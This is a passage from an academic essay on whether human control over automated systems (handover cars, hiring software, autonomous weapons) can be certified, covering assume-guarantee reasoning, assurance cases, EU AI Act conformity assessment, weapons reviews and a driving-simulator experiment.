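How much emergence matters to a certifier depends on how strongly one defines it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies system safety to AI, uses a mild definition. A property is emergent if it is simple to describe at the level of the whole but needlessly complicated to describe in terms of components. Someone with enough patience could still work it out from the components and their connections. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a report on automated driving, defines complex systems by a stronger kind of emergence, which is behavior that people would not predict even if they knew the parts and their interactions.

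Where only the mild kind is present, the problem with part-by-part checking is that it omits the interactions between parts, which an assessor can add to the analysis.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists have a method for this called assume-guarantee reasoning. The engineer claims only that a part behaves well if its surroundings meet stated assumptions. For the handover car, with invented figures, the method works as follows.

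1. She writes down an assumption and a guarantee for each part. If the lens is clean and there is no fog, the camera software requests help at least ten seconds before the car meets something it cannot handle. If a request arrives, the alert sounds within half a second. If the driver is awake and has at least nine seconds, she is in control within eight.
2. She looks for a guarantee that makes each assumption true. The alert needs a request, which the camera software supplies. The driver needs nine seconds, and ten minus a half leaves her nine and a half. Logicians say that these assumptions are now discharged.
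3. She collects the assumptions that are left: a clean lens, no fog and a driver who is awake. A lens washer may take care of one, and a ban on using the automation in fog may take care of another if something enforces it. Nothing in this car takes care of the third.
4. When she has discharged every assumption, she may conclude that the whole works. The driver will be in control with at least a second and a half to spare.

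For two parts $M_1$ and $M_2$ the rule is

$$\frac{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_1\, \langle A \rangle \qquad \langle A \rangle\, M_2\, \langle G \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle G \rangle}$$

If $M_1$ guarantees $A$ without assuming anything, and $M_2$ guarantees $G$ as long as $A$ holds, then the two running together guarantee $G$.

The reasoning becomes harder when two parts depend on each other. Suppose the car stays in its lane as long as the driver has not jerked the wheel, and the driver does not jerk the wheel as long as the car has stayed in its lane. This is circular but sound. The car starts in its lane, and each guarantee relies only on what the other party has done up to that moment, so neither can be the first to fail. The same reasoning fails for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If the car gives up control once the driver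 has taken it, and the driver takes control once the car has given it up, both guarantees can hold forever without a handover.

The method would have helped with Mars Polar Lander only if somebody had written down the critical assumption, because engineers can't discharge an assumption they haven't noticed. The touchdown software was correct on the assumption that two consecutive readings from a leg meant the lander was on the ground. The behaviour of the legs contradicted this, and anyone who had tried to discharge the assumption would have had to ask about leg deployment.

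Human behavior is also harder to verify than software. An engineer may be able to prove from the code that a request always triggers the alert, but the guarantee that the driver takes control within eight seconds is a prediction based on how that driver or others have behaved in the past.

### A property that composition does not preserve

Even when every assumption has been shown to hold, the basic rule works only for some kinds of property. It works for those that an observer can judge from a single run, such as whether a car stays in its lane on a given trip. When an engineer connects two parts, each still behaves in ways its specification allowed, so a statement that was true of every run of a part remains true.

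Information-flow security, which requires that outsiders cannot work out a secret from what they observe, is different. Daryl McCullough showed in the 1980s that two systems can each satisfy a standard version of it while their combination does not. Something like this can happen if a hospital computer stores whether a patient is infected as a 1 or a 0. The computer receives a coin flip, also a 1 or a 0, from a second machine and publishes "same" or "different" depending on whether the two digits match. Someone who sees only this output learns nothing about the patient, because both answers are equally likely whether or not the patient is infected. The second machine prints every coin flip in a public maintenance log, which also reveals nothing by itself because the machine has no information about patients. But anyone who reads both the output and the log can tell whether the patient is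 infected.

Secrecy fails here because it depends on more than one possible run. The system must have been able to produce the same outputs if the secret had been different. The coin makes that possible as long as nobody sees it, but the log reveals it. The engineer could assume that nothing else reveals the coin, but then she has to check every other part of the system, including parts that have nothing to do with patients.

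Tracking is counterfactual too, and its requirement that irrelevant changes make no difference has the same form as secrecy. Tracking also requires a system to respond to relevant changes, and that responsiveness can be lost when parts are combined. Suppose a car has an alarm that gets louder as danger increases, and its driver wears headphones that cancel incoming noise. Both devices respond correctly to their inputs, but the driver doesn't hear the alarm. This doesn't prove that tracking can never carry over from parts to wholes, but a certifier who assumes that it does needs an argument for the particular system.

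### Five steps at 98%

The success of a single handover is a simpler matter, because an observer can settle it by watching that handover, and simple arithmetic limits how much the combination can hide. All the figures here are invented. Suppose tests show that each of the five steps (the warning sounds, the driver notices, she understands, she has authority to act, she has time to act) succeeds on 98% of occasions. If the steps are independent, the whole handover succeeds with probability

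$$0.98^5 \approx 0.904.$$

The assessor may have no idea whether they are independent. A tired driver, for example, may be bad at both noticing and understanding. But each step fails on only 2% of occasions. If no two failures ever fall on the same occasion, 10% of handovers fail and 90% succeed. If all the failures fall on the same occasions, only 2% of handovers fail. Whatever the dependence, the answer lies between these extremes:

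$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{5} (1 - p_i) \;\leq\; P(\text{handover}) \;\leq\; \min_i p_i.$$

Now suppose that once the car is on the road and warnings have become rare, drivers notice only 60% of them. (Experimenters have measured lapses of this kind.) The other four rates stay the same.

| | Failures never coincide | Steps independent | Failures coincide as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps at 98% | 90% | 90.4% | 98% |
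| Noticing at 60%, the rest at 98% | 52% | 55.3% | 60% |

The two rows do not overlap. An assessor who had assumed the worst about dependence would still have promised 90%, when the true figure could not be more than 60%. The error came from her assumption that drivers would notice warnings at the same rate in use as in her test. Her arithmetic did not cause it, and the test itself may have been accurate, since the drivers did notice 98% of the warnings then. With longer chains, the arithmetic gives a wider range. For twenty steps at 98% each, it shows only that the whole succeeds between 60% and 98% of the time.

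The driver's rate of noticing looked like a property of the driver alone, but it depends on how often the car alerts her. Suppose the manufacturer improves the camera software so much that the car needs help once per thousand hours instead of ten times, and that the rarer alerts cause her rate of noticing to fall from 98% to 60%. If the steps are independent, the old car had about one failed handover per thousand hours, and the new one has about one per 2,200. The improvement has made the car safer but the driver worse at taking control. Someone certifying human control might therefore reject a change that a safety engineer would accept.

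### Measuring the whole

People can still observe the behaviour of the whole even when the stronger kind of emergence prevents them from predicting it. Aviation regulators, for example, want the makers of large airliners to show that a full load of people can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. The result depends on the doors, the slides, the aisles, the crew and the way a crowd moves, and nobody could predict it from any one of these alone. Manufacturers have shown it by filling a cabin with volunteers and timing their evacuation.

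Control can be measured in a similar way. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* that control involves control loops, which engineers can build and test. They trace the concern with controllability back to aviation and the Cooper-Harper scale of 1969. The scale is built around the question "Is it controllable?" and gives a ten-point rating of an aircraft's handling, which applies to the pilot and aircraft together.

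An assessor could do the same for the handover car by letting a hundred ordinary drivers use it for several months, triggering one unannounced handover for each of them and counting how many succeed. If 55 do, the success rate for drivers and roads like these is probably between 45% and 65%. She needs no theory of how the five steps combine to make this estimate. She would need to examine the individual steps to decide what to repair, because the count does not show whether the drivers who failed missed the warning or misunderstood it.

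So an emergent property can still be certifiable. If control is emergent, a certifier should not infer it from a list of parts, but should ask how much of the whole system she can test and under what conditions. In the airliner test, for example, the volunteers know they are taking part in an evacuation, and there is no fire. Burton and McDermid also expect that some unknown conditions that expose a car's limitations will always remain after testing. ISO 21448, the standard for this kind of risk, gives no method for setting a numerical limit on how many are acceptable. Behavioural evidence alone, such as a count of successful handovers, also does not establish whether the tracing condition is met.

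### Assurance cases

Safety engineers can combine tests of parts with tests of the whole in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. For the handover car, the top claim might be that drivers on dry motorways will regain control in time. They divide this into smaller claims, explain why those claims together would establish the top one, and attach evidence to each. The bench test of the alert supports the claim that the warning sounds, and the trial with a hundred drivers supports the claim about the whole handover. Unlike a checklist of the same evidence, an assurance case has to explain why a working alert is a reason to believe anything about the driver.

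*Mind the gaps*, a 2020 paper by Burton, Habli and colleagues, supplies much of the background and combines engineering, ethics and law. It begins with the "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. Engineers may be unable to write a complete specification for a car in open traffic, which can leave it unclear who is morally responsible for harm and who has to pay for it. Burton and McDermid later distinguished several reasons to doubt an assurance case. The evidence may be weak, the reasoning may not hold, the claim itself may be the wrong one, or a sound argument may become unsound as the system, its environment and people's expectations change.

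Porter and colleagues have extended the method to ethics. Their ethics assurance argument is a template for showing that using a particular autonomous system in a particular context is ethically acceptable. It uses the principles of justice, beneficence, non-maleficence and respect for human autonomy, supported by transparency. They illustrate it with a hypothetical robotaxi service. A claim about human control would fit naturally under respect for autonomy.

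An assurance case is the best available answer to the objection from emergence. Its top claim is about the whole system in use, not a component such as the override button, and evidence about a part counts only where the argument connects it to that claim. An assurance case also helps with the endless counterexamples to any list of properties, such as a drowsy driver or a display in the wrong language. A checklist leaves these out, but an assurance case can include the explicit assumption that nothing else interferes, which a reviewer can then challenge.

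Some of the premises are about people, though, and the structure of the argument does not prove them. One is that supervisors will notice rare warnings and act on them. A case can cite simulator results, but somebody still has to show that they hold in the third year of ownership. Another is that the people the case names as responsible understand the system and accept the role. A signed job description proves that a company assigned the responsibility, but the person who signed it may know very little about the software. A robotaxi operator who argues that residents accept the service must show that the residents it consulted resemble the rest, and that both groups understood what they were accepting.

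The case also relies on what people do after approval. If it assumes two remote supervisors for every ten vehicles, it becomes false when a manager cuts the number to one, even though no part of any vehicle has changed. Its authors can update the case with field data, as long as someone collects the data and is willing to report bad news.

Finally, somebody has to read the argument critically. More than fifty experts had identified the danger from Mars Polar Lander's touchdown sensors, but a written description of the software and its tests satisfied them.

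## Documentary assessment: what conformity assessment and weapons review establish

Regulators must decide whether to admit a product before most of its users have seen it, so they have little choice but to rely heavily on written descriptions, as the experts who reviewed Mars Polar Lander did. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa all require some human involvement in automated decisions, but Langer, Lazar and Baum consider those rules less specific than the EU AI Act's (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, 2025). The Act requires what it calls human oversight for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or recognizes faces.

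The handover car and the factory robot arm are mostly outside the Act's procedures. Cars go through vehicle type approval, and in July 2026 an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved machinery out as well. The European Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Hiring software is still fully subject to the Act.

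### What Article 14 requires of the design

Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, appoints those people. The provider has to supply the system in a way that enables them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

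- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or something similar.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read the last two points as requiring self-control and causal power (the ability to change what happens). Understanding the system corresponds to what they call epistemic access. In their own theory, an overseer also needs fitting intentions, which none of the five points mentions. A personnel officer who understands the hiring software, knows about automation bias and has an override button may still lack fitting intentions if her main aim is to clear her queue by Friday.

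The words "can" and "enabled" make this a requirement about what is possible. Let $E(x, s)$ mean that people oversee system $x$ effectively under arrangement $s$, which covers who they are, how many there are, their training and their workload. A provider who has shown that effective oversight is possible has shown

$$\exists s \; E(x, s),$$

while an applicant whom the software ranks last needs

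$$E(x, s_d),$$

where $s_d$ is the arrangement at the company she applied to. The second statement implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second. Article 14 narrows the difference by requiring oversight measures to suit the context of use, so a provider can't rely on an arrangement that no customer would adopt. Many arrangements that customers do adopt may still be bad ones.

One paragraph of the article goes further and requires that, when a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, the deployer not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. An inspector can easily check the file for two signatures, but they don't show whether the checks were separate, and the value of the second check depends on that. Suppose each person wrongly accepts one false match in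 ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept about one false match in a hundred. If the second person sees the first one's answer and always agrees, both will still accept one in ten.

### Who assesses the product

Article 43 determines the procedure, which depends on the kind of system.

| Kind of system | Procedure | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other uses in Annex III | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
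| Biometric systems in Annex III | Internal control if the provider has fully applied recognized standards, otherwise Annex VII | The provider or a notified body |
| Products under the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The product's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the product |

Under internal control, the provider assesses itself. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, and nobody outside the company has to read the documentation first.

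A notified body is an independent organization designated by a national authority to carry out assessments. It reads the documentation, but it can also demand further tests, and it must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. A documentary procedure can therefore include experiments. However, according to the European Union's 2026 regulation, biometrics is currently the only Annex III use in which notified bodies have a role.

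Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system to ensure that it performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight in Article 14. This could be read as a duty to test whether people can oversee the system, but the Act does not describe such a test or require anyone resembling the eventual overseers to take part.

The files will consist largely of records about organizational processes and documentation. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided Articles 8 to 15 into separate obligations, splitting the text at its numbered points and at verbs such as "shall". They discarded 24 of the resulting 111 candidates, including mere permissions and duties of the Commission, and four raters who worked in AI engineering and research classified the remaining 87. Most of these required an organizational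 process or a document, and only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI. The count doesn't measure importance, since one obligation about representative data may matter more than several about contact details, but it does indicate what an assessor will spend most of her time reading.

### What Article 26 leaves to the deployer

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. Deployers remain free to organize their own resources and activities. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the July 2026 consolidated version, which still includes the duty to assign competent overseers.

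In a hypothetical case, a software company finishes a hiring tool in March and has two experienced recruiters test it. Each reviews forty applications a day, with the reasons for every score on the screen, and they catch most of the bad rankings. In June the company completes its documentation and signs the declaration. A supermarket chain buys the tool in September and assigns oversight to one personnel officer, who reviews applications on Mondays and finds 900 waiting. At thirty seconds each, they take her seven and a half hours. The June documentation is still accurate, but it describes review by two recruiters with plenty of time, and the officer the applicants now depend on had no part in the assessment.

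The company could have dealt with this in its instructions for use. Article 14 provides for oversight measures that the provider identifies and the deployer carries out, so the instructions could have limited each reviewer to sixty applications a day. The supermarket would then be breaching its own duty under Article 26 by exceeding that limit. This is the assume-guarantee pattern again. The provider guarantees that oversight works as long as the workload stays within the limit, and the deployer has to keep it there. The conformity assessment can check that the instructions state this assumption, but it couldn't establish that the assumption holds, because there was no deployer in June. Providers also have a commercial reason to be vague, since a limit of sixty makes the tool look more expensive than a requirement for "a sufficient number of trained staff".

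The Act requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and firms that assess people for credit or for life and health insurance, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight, but this only records their plans. Most companies that buy hiring software have no equivalent duty, and an authority will normally look at their staffing only if it investigates them later.

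Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of AI recruitment tools. They call compliance with the technical requirements only "a first level of conformity", because the rest depends on procedures in the organization that uses the system. They also describe a similar gap further up the supply chain, where a hiring tool may rely on another company's language model to read résumés and score applicants. The tool's provider is responsible for compliance but may not get enough information about the model to demonstrate compliance, and the deployer who is supposed to oversee the tool then knows even less.

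The 2026 amendments weakened a neighbouring duty. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now must take measures to support its development, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent, so the change matters less for them than for other staff. But neither article gives an assessor a measurable standard of understanding.

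### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change, made after the system has entered the market or service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. If the software company replaces the model that scores applicants with a more accurate one that gives no reasons, officers can no longer interpret the scores as they did, so a new assessment is due unless the company had planned for the change in the original assessment. A system that continues to learn after sale doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A deployer that substantially modifies a system takes on the provider's obligations.

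All of this concerns changes to the AI system. If the supermarket moves its trained officer to another department and gives her password to a temp, it may be breaching Article 26, but it has not modified the software, so no new conformity assessment is required. The same is true if it doubles the workload, or if a manager hints that overrides slow things down. Any of these changes could reduce human control more than a new version of the software would. The law therefore offers some protection for the third inference, from control at approval to control in later use, when the machine changes, but much less when the people or their working conditions change.

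### Late dates and unfinished standards

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Under the 2026 amendments, Article 14 applies to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

The amending regulation gives a grace period to products that reach the market before those dates. Once a company has lawfully sold a single unit, it may keep selling the same type and model without further certification unless it significantly changes the design. A company that first sells its hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without a conformity assessment, and it would have a reason to avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make oversight easier.

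One cause of the postponement was that the technical standards were late. They matter because a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The coming standard for human oversight is EN 18229-1, according to *Article 14 AI Act*, a guide by the consultancy Advisori. In September 2026 Schnitzer and colleagues still described the harmonised standards as work in progress. Until they appear, a provider has to argue directly from the wording of the Act, with whatever help it gets from national guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency.

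ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international specification published in 2024, covers the related idea of controllability. It starts from the machine's states and addresses whether an outside party can observe and change them, how control passes from one party to another, what resources the transfer takes, and what happens if something is uncertain during the transfer. It also covers verification and validation. The specification suits the handover car well because it treats a handover as a process that takes time and can go wrong, while Article 14 mentions only a person's ability to intervene.

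Controllability is also a weaker idea than human oversight because it does not require a human. ISO's vocabulary defines it as a property that lets a human "or another external agent" intervene in a system's functioning, so a second program that monitored the hiring tool and could switch it off would make the tool controllable. Whoever intervenes does not have to understand the system or be accountable for it, so a controllable system can fail the tracing condition completely.

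### Seven checks and no tests

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a working checklist. It groups the Act's obligations under eleven headings, divides them into 48 smaller requirements and attaches 66 verification activities. It describes Article 14 as requiring systems to operate "under meaningful human control", although the article does not use that phrase, and gives the Article 14 heading seven activities. The researchers also tried the scheme on unfinished software from the Swedish truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network.

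| Activity | What the assessor confirms | What the Scania case offers |
|---|---|---|
| Manual override | A person can take control at any time during operation | Engineers and operators can override the software during development |
| Supervisory control | Operators are able to supervise and to intervene when necessary | Engineers verify its outputs before these enter final decisions |
| Strategic governance | The organization has defined and documented its oversight | Advice to define who authorizes deployment and changes |
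| Informed consent | Users get clear information and can refuse | Users agreed to data collection for research and model development |
| User preferences | The system adapts to users' settings | Advice to let fleet operators adjust how sensitive the alerts are |
| Opting in or out | Users can switch AI functions on and off | No entry |
| Audit trails | Tamper-evident logs record what the system does | Logs record decisions, rule activations and overrides |

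Each activity in the scheme is either a control or a test. Controls are process-based, such as documentation, governance and organizational safeguards. Tests are empirical evaluations of how a system behaves under stated conditions. All seven activities for human oversight are controls, but under technical robustness Buscemi and colleagues list five tests and two controls, one of which is a check that the system can hand over to a human when it fails.

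An assessor who completed all seven activities would know that an override exists, that someone is assigned to supervise, that the organization has documented its arrangements, that users have certain choices, and that the logs are in order. The assessor would not know whether the supervisor notices the software's errors or overrides the right decisions. The second activity comes closest to establishing this, because an assessor could test operators' ability to supervise by introducing faults into the system and watching how the operators respond. But a description of the procedure can be enough to satisfy that control. Three of the seven activities concern users' choices, which Article 14 doesn't mention, and none addresses automation bias, which the article explicitly includes.

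The Scania entry for the override shows how a check can pass on evidence about something else. The check is whether a person can take control at any time during operation, but the evidence is that engineers can overrule the software and relabel its data during development. Scania intends the software to work in real time inside moving vehicles, without those engineers present. The mismatch may only reflect the project's early stage. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their mapping as exhaustive or as the only way to verify compliance, and they say that controls and tests complement each other. Someone could add tests of supervisors to the scheme without changing its structure.

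### How much oversight is enough

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate from a switch. A person is a gate if the process can't produce a decision without her, like a manager who has to approve every hire. She is a switch if the process runs by default but she can stop or change it. Confirming that an override works shows that somebody can be a switch. To be an overseer in the paper's sense, she must also be systematically prepared, and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene in ways that substantially reduce risks. Baum and Laux regard the right causal position as typically necessary for effective oversight but never sufficient.

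Their distinction also explains why mandatory approval proves little. A manager who clicks "approve" on every recommendation is causally necessary for each decision but may still exercise no judgement, like the person in Article 36's example who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on.

Langer and colleagues describe an additional, empirical test in which overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether the overseers noticed faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the right decisions. If the company plants 20 unjustified rejections among several hundred applications and officers catch 14, the best estimate of their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. The company also has to count how many sound rankings the officers overturn, because an officer who rejects everything the software proposes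 will catch all 20.

A larger study would narrow the interval, but nobody has said what rate is enough. Baum and Laux say a threshold is hard to set because there is no ground truth for "safe enough" and because the effectiveness of oversight depends on interacting technical, individual and contextual factors. If the software wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants and officers catch 70% of those cases, 1.5% of qualified applicants are still rejected because of the software. An employer may consider that a substantial reduction while the applicants may not, and measurement cannot settle their disagreement.

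Legislators set a blood alcohol limit despite the first difficulty, and a regulator could likewise decide that overseers of hiring software must catch 80% of planted errors and overturn no more than 5% of sound rankings. The second difficulty is more serious, since a rate measured with rested recruiters in a quiet office is weak evidence of how well the officer with 900 applications would do. A detection rate depends on the people, software and workload, so a regulator using such a threshold would also have to specify the working conditions, and someone would have to check them.

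Checklists are cheap and their results can be compared between companies, whereas experiments need expertise and money and may have to be repeated after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two, using an experiment where a checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without a testable standard, an organization can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best that was possible, and an auditor has no basis for disputing this.

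### Certification in place of control

One way to avoid choosing a number is to require only that the machine do better than a person would. M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed this for weapons in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in the magazine Technology and Society. She considers meaningful human control too ill-defined to be useful, because it could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from thousands of miles away, or that somebody monitors it until impact and can abort. She thinks people under time pressure in combat are bad at such tasks, and that governments should instead demand "meaningful human certification" of the weapon.

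Her argument rests on two attacks in which people had control in the ordinary sense. In May 1999 a US aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The planners meant to hit a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but their maps were faulty and their review process failed to catch the error. In April 1994 American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a controller on the same plane who was talking to the fighters was never told. One investigation found 130 human errors that contributed.

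Cummings distinguishes the cases by their degree of uncertainty. The warehouse was a fixed target, and planners usually have days or weeks to choose such targets. The helicopters were moving, and the pilots had little time. She concludes that weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missile can already replace pilots against fixed, well-mapped targets, but that people still have to identify moving targets because computer vision is too unreliable.

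She would certify at two layers. At the strategic layer, senior people certify that a target is legitimate and state under what conditions. At the design layer, the weapon must be shown to be significantly better than humans in similar circumstances at identifying the target, responding to unexpected events and respecting the rules of engagement. If it is, she thinks commanders would be obliged to use it.

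The design test certifies performance. A weapon that misidentifies one target in a thousand where pilots misidentify five could pass even if nobody could recall it, its makers couldn't explain its mistakes and its commander believed it was infallible. No single person would have the understanding that tracing requires. The test doesn't establish tracking either, because an average error rate can hide which mistakes the weapon makes. Pilots' errors may be spread across fog, fatigue and bad radio links, while all of the weapon's errors might involve school buses. The weapon would make fewer errors than pilots but fail to respond to one of the most important reasons for holding fire.

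The strategic layer, by contrast, is much closer to meaningful human control than Cummings suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require anyone to guide the weapon in flight. A commander can satisfy their tracing condition by choosing the target in advance, understanding what the missile can do and accepting responsibility. Cummings is therefore rejecting real-time control more than control as they understand it. Cummings also wants to end American manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents, which would give more people a reason to care about what they certify.

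Her first case is awkward for this layer. The bomb that hit the embassy went to the coordinates it was given, so a better guidance system would still have hit the embassy. The failure was in the review of the target, the kind of step she wants governments to rely on. She concedes that people make mistakes in such reviews but replies that the line of accountability is clear. Clear accountability helps to establish afterwards who was responsible, but it did not give anybody in the planning process a correct idea of what they were about to bomb.

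The attack on the helicopters raises the question of which pilots a weapon should be compared with. A machine that could tell a Black Hawk from an Iraqi helicopter might have prevented the attack, so the case supports her on identification. But the pilots performed badly partly because information held aboard the radar plane did not reach them. If the weapon only has to outperform pilots in that situation, the standard is low, and a military could meet it by running its communications badly. The standard would be much higher if the weapon were compared with pilots who had received the information.

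Whether Cummings's test is sufficient depends on why people want human control. If the purpose is to reduce mistaken killings, a weapon that makes fewer of them is preferable whoever controls it, and the test measures the right thing. If people also want someone to be justly responsible for each death, as Sparrow does, a lower error rate isn't enough. The test is also not yet available. Cummings wrote that certifying an autonomous system as better than humans at a complex safety-critical task was an unsolved problem for both military and civilian systems, and that engineers did not know how to test for errors in unforeseen conditions. Computer vision has improved since 2019, but that improvement doesn't establish how a classifier will behave in a battle unlike its tests.

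### What weapons reviews check

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons and determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers look at evidence such as the design, the intended use and test results, and ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and whether a treaty bans it. The protocol does not prescribe a method or oblige states to publish their findings.

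In such a review, human control matters only indirectly, where the weapon's lawfulness depends on it. The sensor-fused munition, which strikes the first object that matches its programmed parameters, may be lawful in a desert but unlawful beside a school bus route. A reviewer can approve it on condition that commanders check the area for civilian vehicles. Like the provider's limit of sixty applications, that condition is an assumption, and it holds only if a commander the reviewer will never meet carries out the check.

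The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it conducts its own legal reviews and has an additional procedure for autonomy in weapons, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) call the directive's definition of autonomous weapons the most commonly cited one. The 2023 version requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although some categories are exempt, including certain supervised defences against incoming attacks.

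This review covers more of the human-AI system than the EU's internal control does. The directive requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must keep within the commander's limits on time and area, or else stop or request further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface, and the services must provide training and doctrine. A military both approves the weapon and employs its operators, so it can include the future crew in the test. The hiring tool's provider could not do this with the supermarket's officer. Still, officials have to decide what level of human judgment is "appropriate", and a favourable review gives them evidence about crews on a test range who have not yet used the weapon in war.

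Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with command, because they think control assumes that people micromanage machines with little autonomy. Under mission command, which many Western armed forces profess to follow, a commander states the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to decide how to carry it out. This would make documents less informative to a certifier. She could read the commander's order, but she could learn whether the people and machines that received it share the commander's understanding of its purpose only by observing what they do.

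### The UN elements

In 2023 the UN expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon may engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train and instruct operators. A reviewer can verify much of this from software and training records. The group's final report of September 2026 requires control and human judgement. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes the report as setting out "elements for an instrument" that could serve as a basis for negotiations.

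The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before the November conference, according to Anews. The conference instead gave the experts two more years. The Red Cross wants the instrument they develop to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. If states agree to that, their reviewers will have to decide how much testing, and under what conditions, is enough to call a weapon predictable, which is the problem Cummings left unsolved.

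## Experiments with human supervisors

Experimenters can make a machine fail on purpose and watch whether the person in charge uses the override that the documents say she has.

### A car that steers towards a motorcyclist

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a driving experiment from Delft, is one of the few attempts to measure meaningful human control directly. The researchers gave 24 drivers a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel with force feedback. The simulated car kept to 50 km/h on a two-lane country road. The drivers had no pedals and had to steer past slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. In every automated trial, the car at some point steered without warning into the path of a motorcyclist, as if it had failed to detect him, and would hit him unless the driver intervened.

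The researchers compared two ways of dividing steering between driver and automation. Under shared control, both turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver feels the automation's push. Under traded control, only one steers at a time. If the driver applies more than 0.2 newton metres, about the torque of a small apple hung from the rim, the automation stops steering. It resumes gradually once she has let go for more than a second. Each driver completed one trial by hand and eight with automation, four in each mode. Each trial lasted about 103 seconds.

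After each automated trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five were based on three of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed. They covered whether the driver had sufficient control, whether the car understood her intentions, whether she understood the car, whether the two worked towards the same goal, and whether she felt responsible. The other two were about safety and trust. The researchers left out the fourth property, the moral operational design domain, because it was identical in both modes.

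Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster under shared steering, and the car did not come as close to a collision. Some of the difference in reaction times may come from the measurement, because the researchers used a different signal in each mode to detect the driver's response. They had also predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they rated the trial, but the data supported only one. The table shows that one and three of the others.

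| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The more the driver and the car fight over the wheel, the less she feels it understands her | Supported (slope −0.34, p = 0.001) |
| The slower her reaction, the weaker her sense of sufficient control | Reversed (slope 0.24, p = 0.01) |
| The closer the car comes to a collision, the weaker her sense of sufficient control | No detectable link (slope 0.03, p = 0.62) |
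| The more often she takes over, the more responsible she feels | No detectable link (slope 0.18, p = 0.90) |

With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one significant result more than half the time. A strict correction divides 0.05 by 15, which gives a threshold of about 0.003. The result on steering conflict meets that threshold, but the reversed result on reaction times does not. A sample of 24 could also miss real links, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that no link exists.

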